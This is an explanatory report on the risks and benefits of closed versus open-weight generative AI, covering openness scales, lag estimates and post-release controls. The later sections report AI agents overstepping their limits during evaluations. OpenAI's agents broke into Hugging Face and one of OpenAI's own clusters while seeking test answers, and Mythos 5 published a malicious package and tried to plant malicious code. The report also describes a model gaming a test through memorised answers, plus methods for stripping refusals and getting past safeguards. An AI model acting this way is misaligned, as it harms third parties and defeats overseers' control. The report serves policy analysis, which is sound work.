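# Risks and Opportunities of Closed and Open-Source Generative AI in the Near to Mid Term

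## What open and closed release mean, and which models are compared

Generative AI models produce text, code, images or video in response to a request. Some developers publish a trained model as a file that anyone can download, while others keep the file and sell access over the internet. In August 2026, the leading models from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could not be downloaded, and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek led among downloadable models, according to The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

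Supporters of publication cite research, lower prices and independence from a handful of companies, while opponents cite misuse that nobody can stop once the model file is published. A developer can publish some parts of its work and withhold others, though both sides tend to speak as though a model were simply open or closed. Much of their disagreement depends on which parts the developer publishes.

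### What is in the file

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they are stored in a file. To produce an answer, a computer combines these numbers with the text so far, calculates which token (a word or a piece of one) should come next, and repeats the step. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes (Simon Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Much smaller models, with about a billion weights, fit on a phone.

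Training sets the weights in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models of different sizes from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, describes the process in unusual detail. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model practises predicting the next token in a body of text, 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest model, and gains most of its knowledge and command of language this way. The team then continued training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including longer documents. In the last stage, the model attempted tasks such as searching the web or using software tools, an automatic checker scored the results, and training adjusted the weights to favour what had worked. A final round of training on worked demonstrations closed the remaining gaps. This last stage took 13.3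 days for the largest model.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or skills. It costs much less than pretraining. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, an organisation using common shortcuts can adapt a general model to its field in hours on one high-end graphics processor.

Refusal training uses similar methods to teach a model to decline harmful requests, but it does not remove the model's knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers have found it hard to remove afterwards. So a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still hold in its weights whatever chemistry its training text contained, which is one reason it matters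 who has the weights.

### Using a model through a service

A closed model runs only on machines its developer controls. People use it through an app, and programs use it through an API (an interface that lets one piece of software call another). Either way, they receive only the model's answer.

This puts the developer between every request and every reply. It can screen both for dangerous content, check who its customers are, keep records and shut accounts. Anthropic shut accounts after it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported. The developer can also change the model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.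 Customers therefore depend on the developer. When Anthropic retired two Claude models in mid-2026, AI Central observed, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working.

People also use open-weight models through services. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison counted seven companies offering the model on one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Unlike users of closed models, customers who dislike one host's rules can switch to another host or download the weights and run the model themselves.

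### Open-weight and open-source

"Open source" has a fairly settled meaning in software, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has extended it to AI. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release data that it cannot legally share, provided that it describes where the data came from and how it was selected and processed. News reports often use the term more loosely, for any downloadable model.

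Few downloadable models meet this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes most so-called open-source models as open-weight, because their developers publish the weights without the training code or data. It gives the example of Meta's Llama, which also came with a restrictive licence. The terms are still used inconsistently. CBS News wrote that Kimi models can be both open-weight and open source, while Willison credited Moonshot with using only the term "open weight" for K3.

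People who have only a model's weights can run it, fine-tune it and examine its internal workings, but they cannot find out what data it was trained on, whether that data included the questions on a test, or whether the developer removed the dangerous material it claims to have removed.

Legal risk, which has little to do with safety, gives developers a reason to withhold their training data. Text scraped from the internet contains copyrighted and personal material. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) explains that once the data is public, anyone can search it for their own work, while claims against developers that keep their data private are harder to prove.

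Four current releases show how the parts can come separately.

| Model | Weights | Training code | Training data | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Use through a service only |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Public | Parts of the infrastructure code | None reported | Moonshot's own licence, with conditions for large businesses |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Public | Kept | Kept | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence |
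| K2-Horizon (MBZUAI) | Public | Public | Pretraining data public; published code can regenerate the rest | Apache 2.0, except one dataset that requires attribution |

Claude and K2-Horizon are at the two ends of the range, with K3 and gpt-oss between them. Which of those two is more open depends on whether one cares more about disclosure or licence terms. Moonshot published a technical report on K3 and some of the software it runs on, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), which does not list training data among the items released. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained gpt-oss, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives this as a reason not to treat the model as fully open. However, the gpt-oss licence lets a company of any size do almost anything with the weights. Moonshot's licence requires a business that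 sells access to models, and whose group earns more than 20 million dollars over twelve months, to get a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Moonshot attached much the same condition to K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

K2-Horizon comes with 380 intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. MBZUAI (2026) launched the six models in September as the largest fully open models in history. They are not the most capable models, and in the team's own tests the largest competes well with open-weight models on software and office tasks but falls behind on expert-level science. Most of the evidence on risk therefore concerns open-weight models near the frontier (the most capable models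 at a given date), such as Kimi, and much less concerns fully open-source models.

Developers can also publish or withhold their safety evaluations, and most report little. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of the ten leading organisations. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after being deliberately fine-tuned for harm. The developers may have done more than they reported, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, but outsiders cannot tell.

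Of the 96 models that the analyst firm RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some form, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), and several developers have both open and closed models. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in the autumn of 2026 but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Meta executive Alexandr Wang said the company generally does not release its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. A model can also go from closed to open. Moonshot first offered K3 as a service, on July 16, and promised in its launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), to publish the weights by July 27, so K3 was closed for those eleven days.

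### A scale of openness, and what it found in 2023

The best-known attempt to measure openness is *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a position paper in favour of responsible open release. It divides the making of a language model into components and rates the openness of each from 1 to 5. Some components are code for training, evaluating or running the model. The others are data, which includes the model's weights as well as the training and evaluation sets.

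| Level | Code | Data (including weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1: not released | D1: not released |
| 2 | C2: public, highly restrictive licence (0–1 points) | D2: available only through a paid API |
| 3 | C3: public, moderately restrictive licence (2–3 points) | D3: public, highly or moderately restrictive licence (0–3 points) |
| 4 | C4: public, slightly restrictive licence (4 points) | D4: public, slightly restrictive licence (4 points) |
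| 5 | C5: public, no restrictions (5 points) | D5: public, no restrictions (5 points) |

The licence earns one point for each of five permissions: to use the component for research, to use it commercially, to modify it freely, to claim copyright in a derived work, and to publish a derived work under a different licence. Apache 2.0 grants all five. Meta's licence for Llama 2 scored three because it limited modification and did not let people relicense what they built.

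Eiras and colleagues applied the scale to 40 prominent language models released from 2019 to 2023. They found a rough balance between open and closed in the parts needed to run a model, but training data and safety evaluation leaned markedly toward closed. Of the 40 models, 23 had weights at D3 or above, meaning that people could obtain them under some licence. Only 14 had pretraining data that clearly reached that level. The later stages were even less open. Of the 14 models with an entry for supervised fine-tuning data, only BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, had made it public. Five models had an entry for automatic safety-testing code, and none of their developers had released it.

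The scale has some oddities. It rates GPT-4's weights D2, above the D1 it gives a model that nobody outside the company can use, although outsiders can't obtain either model's weights. It measures licensing rather than reproducibility, so a developer that explained its training carefully but withheld the code gets the same C1 as one that explained nothing, as Eiras and colleagues acknowledge. A single yes-or-no point for commercial use also fits a licence like K3's badly, because K3 is free for small firms but large hosting companies need a contract to use it.

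Those 40 models are now dated, but newer ones show the same pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss has the same profile as Mistral 7B had in 2023, with weights at D5 and training data at D1. The share of model downloads that went to models with disclosed training data fell from more than 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they reveal about their models, still found that developers of open-weight models did better on average than developers of closed ones. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, arguably the three most prominent open developers that year, all scored in the bottom half. K2-Horizon remains an exception, showing that a university team can publish nearly everything about a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

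### Near, mid and long term

The phrase "near to mid term" comes from the same paper, in which Eiras and colleagues define three stages by how widely people use the technology and what it can do, rather than by a number of years. In the near term, people explore and experiment with existing technology. In the mid term, they adopt it widely and developers scale it up, but capabilities do not improve radically. Eiras and colleagues describe benefits and risks as growing along a predictable curve in this stage, and they expected AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, to spread. The long term begins with a technological advance that brings dramatically greater capabilities, such as a new kind of architecture or a way to learn much more from the same data.

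Much of the paper's argument rests on its definition of the near to mid term. It judges catastrophic risks, such as chemical warfare, to be "not a substantial concern for existing models given their limited capabilities", and infers that safety in this period mainly means preventing toxic content, dangerous advice and obedience to malicious instructions. If those are the main harms, the case for open release is fairly easy to make, because closed models produce them too. The longer version, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), explicitly ties the near to mid term to models with capabilities similar to those available when it was written.

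This was a reasonable description of early 2024, but it is much harder to apply to late 2026. Casper and colleagues note that during 2025, developers of closed models began to report that their systems were approaching critical risk thresholds. In 2026, according to CBS News, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, even though it had a commercial incentive to play down such dangers. On the other hand, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies found K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The 2024 conclusion might therefore still hold for some models and some kinds of harm, but defending it now requires new evidence, because it can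 no longer rest on the premise that the models are too limited to matter.

The definitions do not settle whether late 2026 belongs to the mid term or the long term, because they combine changes in the technology with changes in what it can do. The technology has not changed in kind, which would place the world still in the mid term. *K2-Horizon* describes models that keep the established Transformer architecture, the design behind most of the 40 models of 2019 to 2023. But what the models can do has changed a great deal, and by that test the world has probably left the mid term.

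In this report, the near to mid term covers the models of late 2026 and those likely to appear over the following two to three years, whatever their capabilities. Estimates cited by Casper and colleagues put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones. If the gap stays close to that, people will be able to download models as capable as today's best closed ones well before the period ends, so a judgement about open release has to cover those models too.

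## How far open models trail closed ones

Casper and colleagues cite a lag of six to twelve months behind closed models, which is one of many estimates. Figures published in 2026 alone range from about two to ten months, mostly because people used different tests and counted the lag differently.

### Calculating the lag

Lag is the time between the date a closed model first reached a level of capability and the date an open-weight model did. On any given test:

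lag = D − T

D is the date the open model's weights became public, and T is the earliest date a closed model scored at least as high.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) published the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares it with closed models on two kinds of hacking test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill such as reverse engineering, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months. The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps in sequence, roughly 20 hours' work for a human expert. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. It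 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

AISI's overall estimate is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than the other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the closed frontier for hacking, so its lag there was at least seven months by the formula. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly by not tuning its set-up to them.

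The lag also grows between open releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared.

### Why a short lag can go with a large gap

Lag is measured in time, while the gap is the difference in score between the best open and closed models on the same day. If closed models improved at a steady rate, the gap would equal that rate multiplied by the lag. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a six-month lag means a gap of about seven points.

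When a closed developer releases a much stronger model, the gap in capability widens immediately, but the lag in months barely changes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, and its lag is four months because it matches a model released before those jumps. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's result.

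The lag indicates how long defenders have before a known capability becomes downloadable, while the gap indicates how much better the best closed tools are than anything an attacker can download today.

### The measurements

Two more estimates came out in the autumn. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on an Epoch index for hacking. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The table lists both with the other estimates.

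| Measured by | Tests | Open models | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Comparison over 17 benchmarks | Nine public benchmarks | Best available, first half of 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Comparison over 17 benchmarks | Eight private benchmarks | Best available, first half of 2026 | 8 to 10 |
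| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Length of task | Best available, to September 1, 2026 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Furniture assembly, from photographs | Best available, September 2026 | 7 |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 | 3 |

For its 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day of the period and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch re-estimated them many times from random resamples of its data and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to open models, and the average lag rose from four months to six when Epoch instead required the open model's estimated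 score to be higher.

Epoch's two figures do not show that the lag has grown, because the earlier analysis used a different method and its estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Open models caught up at one point in that period, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

The comparison over 17 benchmarks used score thresholds, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. This gave about 110 measurements. The method tends to produce longer lags than the formula above. If an open model jumps from 30% to 50% on a test, the formula counts only the time since a closed model first reached 50%, but the threshold method can also count the time since one first reached 35%, which is usually longer. On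 both the public and the private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

Changes to the tests can also be mistaken for changes in the models. In Mozilla's September report, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. By late November, the closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the open Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Closed models had improved in between, but Artificial Analysis had also changed the tests in the index. Raschka used another of the firm's indices, meant for comparisons over time, on which the same two models score 368 and 337.

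### Public tests, private tests and uneven skills

The lag was about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, most likely because of contamination. When a public test's questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, the model can recall answers instead of working them out. The threshold method cannot explain the difference, since both measurements used it.

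The security company Irregular found a clear case of contamination when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model's memory of the code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so contamination explains the longer lag on private benchmarks only if open models benefit from it more. Epoch AI considers it plausible that open developers work harder to raise their public benchmark scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, also suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, but considers it naive to attribute their success to this, because their models perform well in actual use.

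Private tests are biased too, because some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models on other companies' servers, where small set-up faults can lower the scores. Several of the eight private benchmarks were also not fully private. The eight-to-ten-month gap on private tests is probably still the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work, though it may be somewhat overstated.

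The lag also varies by skill. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched DeepSeek V4-Pro on a general index to a closed model only 2.2 months older, but AISI found the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks and at least seven behind on long attacks. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla's July report found open models at or near parity in coding, following instructions and general knowledge, but behind in reasoning, finding information in long documents and complex agentic tasks. @IT reported that Kimi K3 came third on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but tenth on the Vals Index, which is closer to office work.

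Lambert's explanation is that code is plentiful on the public internet, while training data for accounting, law or medicine is mostly private and expensive. If that is right, open models will stay closest to closed ones in coding and lag most in specialist professional work.

### What moves the lag

Open developers save time by copying closed developers' methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers had reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Closed developers also copy from open ones, since they read their papers and can study their models.

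Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, saves more. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar text. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to fine-tune several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3%, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where guessing would score about 25%, the three scored 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8%. The small models learned to solve mathematics problems far better than they learned science.

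Epoch AI estimates, on admittedly patchy evidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power. But distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts, and they may do well on particular benchmarks without being good in general. Skill at long tasks usually also requires reinforcement learning, the kind of scored practice used to train the K2-Horizon models. Developers have to build or buy the simulated environments for this training, and Lambert reports that Chinese developers often buy them at a steep discount some time after the leading American companies have paid full price.

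How much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation is disputed. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of these outputs, while about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. However, Anthropic competes with all three companies, and several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation accounts for their progress.

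Limited computing power is the largest handicap for developers of open models. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, so Chinese developers have rented them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Department of Commerce has now tightened the rules on renting too, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has delayed its next models as a result. DeepSeek is moving to Chinese chips, but Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. The controls matter for open models because most of the leading ones are Chinese. They don't restrict American open developers such as Amazon, but its Ergo model was still 175 days behind when its weights were released on December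 1.

All these lags are counted from the date a closed model became available, which can be long after it was trained. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders of important software. By September, an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), described GLM-5.3 as similarly capable of building complete cyberattack tools on its own. So the defenders' head start was about five months at most. More recently, OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict text, which improved further from GPT-6.2 to an unreleased successor (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

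Finally, the lag depends on whether a few companies decide to publish their models' weights. If Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro's weights, the lag on Raschka's index on December 3 could have been as long as 177 days (Ergo's figure) instead of 93. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as a service. Developers that do publish weights are also taking longer to release them after announcing a model, and @IT reports that the reasons have shifted from safety review to commercial judgement. Moonshot offered K3 only as a service for eleven days, which accounts for part of K3's 95-day lag.

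### The next two years

Some trends suggest that open models will catch up with closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that, in each era, open models matched the first closed model in about half the time it took in the era before. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which opened the reasoning era in 2024, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the current era. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

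Neither trend is a safe basis for a forecast. The halving is based on three eras whose starting points Cloutier and colleagues chose. It also covers only the time open models take to match the first closed model of each era, which closed developers have usually surpassed by then. Another halving would bring that time below two and a half months, less than the three months Epoch allows for a training run alone. The rates from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, imply a steadily shrinking lag, but the lag grew in the comparison over 17 benchmarks.

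The reasons to expect a longer lag are more concrete. Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, closed developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning, and the White House has threatened sanctions over distillation. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months, though it gives no calculation. Closed developers may also gain from training directly on their users' feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes this as the first clear technical area where they could dominate. They can also use more and better AI systems in their own research.

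Chinese developers could offset some of this by smuggling chips, renting them by other routes or getting better ones from domestic manufacturers. Epoch AI thought in April that the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and changes in chip access since then make narrowing even less likely. An American company with far more computing power could narrow the gap between open and closed models by releasing its best models openly, but none of the three leading American companies does so.

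A lag of three to ten months, depending on the task, therefore seems a reasonable expectation for the next two years. Even at ten months, open models would match the closed models available in December 2026 by about October 2027. The lag would probably grow much longer than ten months only if the strongest open developers stopped publishing their weights.

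## What a developer can still control after release

If people can download models by late 2027 that are as capable as today's best closed ones, the control a developer keeps over a model after release will matter a great deal. Refusal training is part of the weights, so every downloaded copy includes it. Filters, identity checks, monitoring, account bans, updates and withdrawal require the developer to run the model on its own machines.

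| Control | In a closed service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests, and the developer can retrain it when people find a way round | The published file still declines, but anyone can train the refusals away |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate software screens every request and reply | The developer can supply a filter, but users choose whether to run it |
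| Identity checks | The developer can ask customers who they are and give vetted ones wider access | Nobody has to check downloaders; a hosting company may check its own customers |
| Monitoring | The developer can search its records for misuse | The developer sees no private use; a host sees only its own traffic |
| Account bans | The developer can cut users off and report them | Users have no account to lose, or can move to another host |
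| Updates | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies keep working |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can delete its own copy and change the licence, but other copies remain |

People often remove refusals from open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. According to CBS News, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a label for models whose refusals someone has removed. Many are probably variants of the same few originals. OpenAI planned for this with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), its study of what an attacker could turn the model into, notes that "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models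 were already public. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal require more resources. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to give longer-lasting protection, at least when a developer filters out whole fields of science.

Filters are easier to remove than refusals, because a user only has to leave them out. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company runs classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) on the inputs and outputs of its public Claude models to block requests such as writing malware. Open developers can publish similar tools, as Meta did with LlamaGuard, but criminals will not add them. In the documentation for gpt-oss, OpenAI tells businesses that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection built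 into its services, and responsible companies will do so at their own expense.

Identity checks let a closed developer widen access for some users as well as restrict it for others. OpenAI (2026) says it runs a programme that gives vetted security teams wider access to its models' hacking capabilities, and that it admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the July 2026 break-in. But people can get past such checks. Anthropic told a US Senate committee that about 25,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, Business Standard reported. Alibaba denies this. If the figures are right, each account averaged about 27 exchanges a day, which is no more than a busy legitimate user might make.

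Bans depend on monitoring, since a developer has to notice misuse before it can act on it. Anthropic, for example, closed accounts over possible biological weapons work and reported them. When several companies host the same open model, each can monitor its own customers, but none can see all use of the model, and a user with enough hardware can avoid these companies by running it themselves.

### GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b

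On April 25, 2025, ChatGPT users received an update of GPT-4o that was overly flattering, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. One cause was that training had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on April 28, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Free users had it back by the next day, with paying users due to follow within hours, The Decoder (2025) reported. Users did not have to do anything to get the repair, but OpenAI had missed the fault before release, and people were exposed to it for several days.

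In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but every copy already downloaded, and every model others had built from it, would keep working as before. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's documentation that it can neither add protections against determined attackers nor revoke their access.

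This makes testing before release much more important. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm as a test and asked outsiders to review its method. One reviewer, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. One urgent recommendation was to recheck a biology test that, in an earlier version, had overstated what models could do.

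A developer can also keep the controls of a closed model for a while by first offering the model only as a service. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases because the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Kimi K3 was available only as a service for eleven days, and UK AISI and CAISI describe the open release as still to come in their assessment of the model. But a trial period protects people only if the developer is prepared to cancel publication, and Moonshot had already promised to release the weights by a fixed date before it could have learned much from the trial.

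### Four disputed claims

Eiras and colleagues dispute four claims in favour of closed models. They suspect that the leading companies exaggerate the risks of openness, possibly for economic reasons. Events since 2024 have supported some of their replies more than others.

Eiras and colleagues concede most on the claim that closed models have inherently stronger safeguards. Several studies had found fewer safety and security weaknesses in closed models. But people had found ways round closed models' refusals, in some cases by using fine-tuning services that the developers sold. Eiras and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely prevent unwanted behaviour. Both points still stand. Anthropic's safeguards did not stop people from using Claude in ways that could support weapons work. The security company Mindgard needed a week to get past the safeguards of Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model.

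Anthropic closed the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, but Mindgard reported its findings to Moonshot and had heard nothing back when CBS News published its story. Even if Moonshot had responded promptly, it could have fixed only its own service and later models. A closed service therefore has a lasting advantage, although the refusals trained into a closed model may be no stronger than those in an open one. However, strict filters on a closed service also block legitimate users, including the Hugging Face staff who were investigating the July break-in.

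Eiras and colleagues expected the difference to shrink as open research produced better safeguards. More than 70 companies argued similarly in a public letter in July 2026 that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. Both sides have products to sell. The evidence so far favours Amodei on safeguards against deliberate misuse, because nobody has built an open model with safeguards that a determined user cannot remove.

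A closed developer can cut off access only as long as nobody else has a copy of the model. Some customers, such as governments, run closed models on their own premises, where the developer may be unable to take them back. Eiras and colleagues also list hacking, leaks, reverse engineering and duplication as ways a developer can lose sole possession. Their clearest example is a model with 70 billion weights from the French company Mistral, which an early customer leaked. Such a leak turns a closed model into an open-weight one without any preparation. Theft is somewhat different, because a government that steals weights may well keep them to itself, which limits how many people can misuse them, but the developer may never find out.

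Anthropic lists theft of model weights among the risks it has to guard against, but it reported no cases in its August account of its security work. By April, it had concluded that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

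OpenAI's defences failed more visibly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI says this did not affect customer data or its products, and it has since tightened access to weights. The agents were only looking for test answers, but an intruder with the same skills might have gone after something more valuable.

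If Anthropic's accusations are true, duplication through distillation is already happening on a large scale, though it copies some of a model's abilities and not its weights. Eiras and colleagues would also be right that closed developers can lose control. But that risk is still different from giving up control on a set date by openly releasing a model's weights.

Eiras and colleagues also doubt that regulation can make closed developers safer. They argue that regulators concentrate on large companies, while other firms release closed models with poor safeguards and criminals build and sell their own. Regulation still has those limits, but events in 2026 suggest that outside pressure on large companies can have some effect. After OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest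 from April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

One company's disclosure exposed another's failures within days, and a legal duty to disclose might expose such failures more reliably. The duty would have to cover internal tests, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. A regulator can impose conditions on the developer of an open-weight model until the model is published. After that, the regulator has to deal with hosts and users one by one.

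Finally, Eiras and colleagues argue that a model's provider need not solve every safety problem. They say the harm a model does depends on who uses it and what other resources they have, and that internet providers, cloud companies, social media firms and the police already prevent much of it. They are partly right about this too. During one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. In a British government test, the same model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

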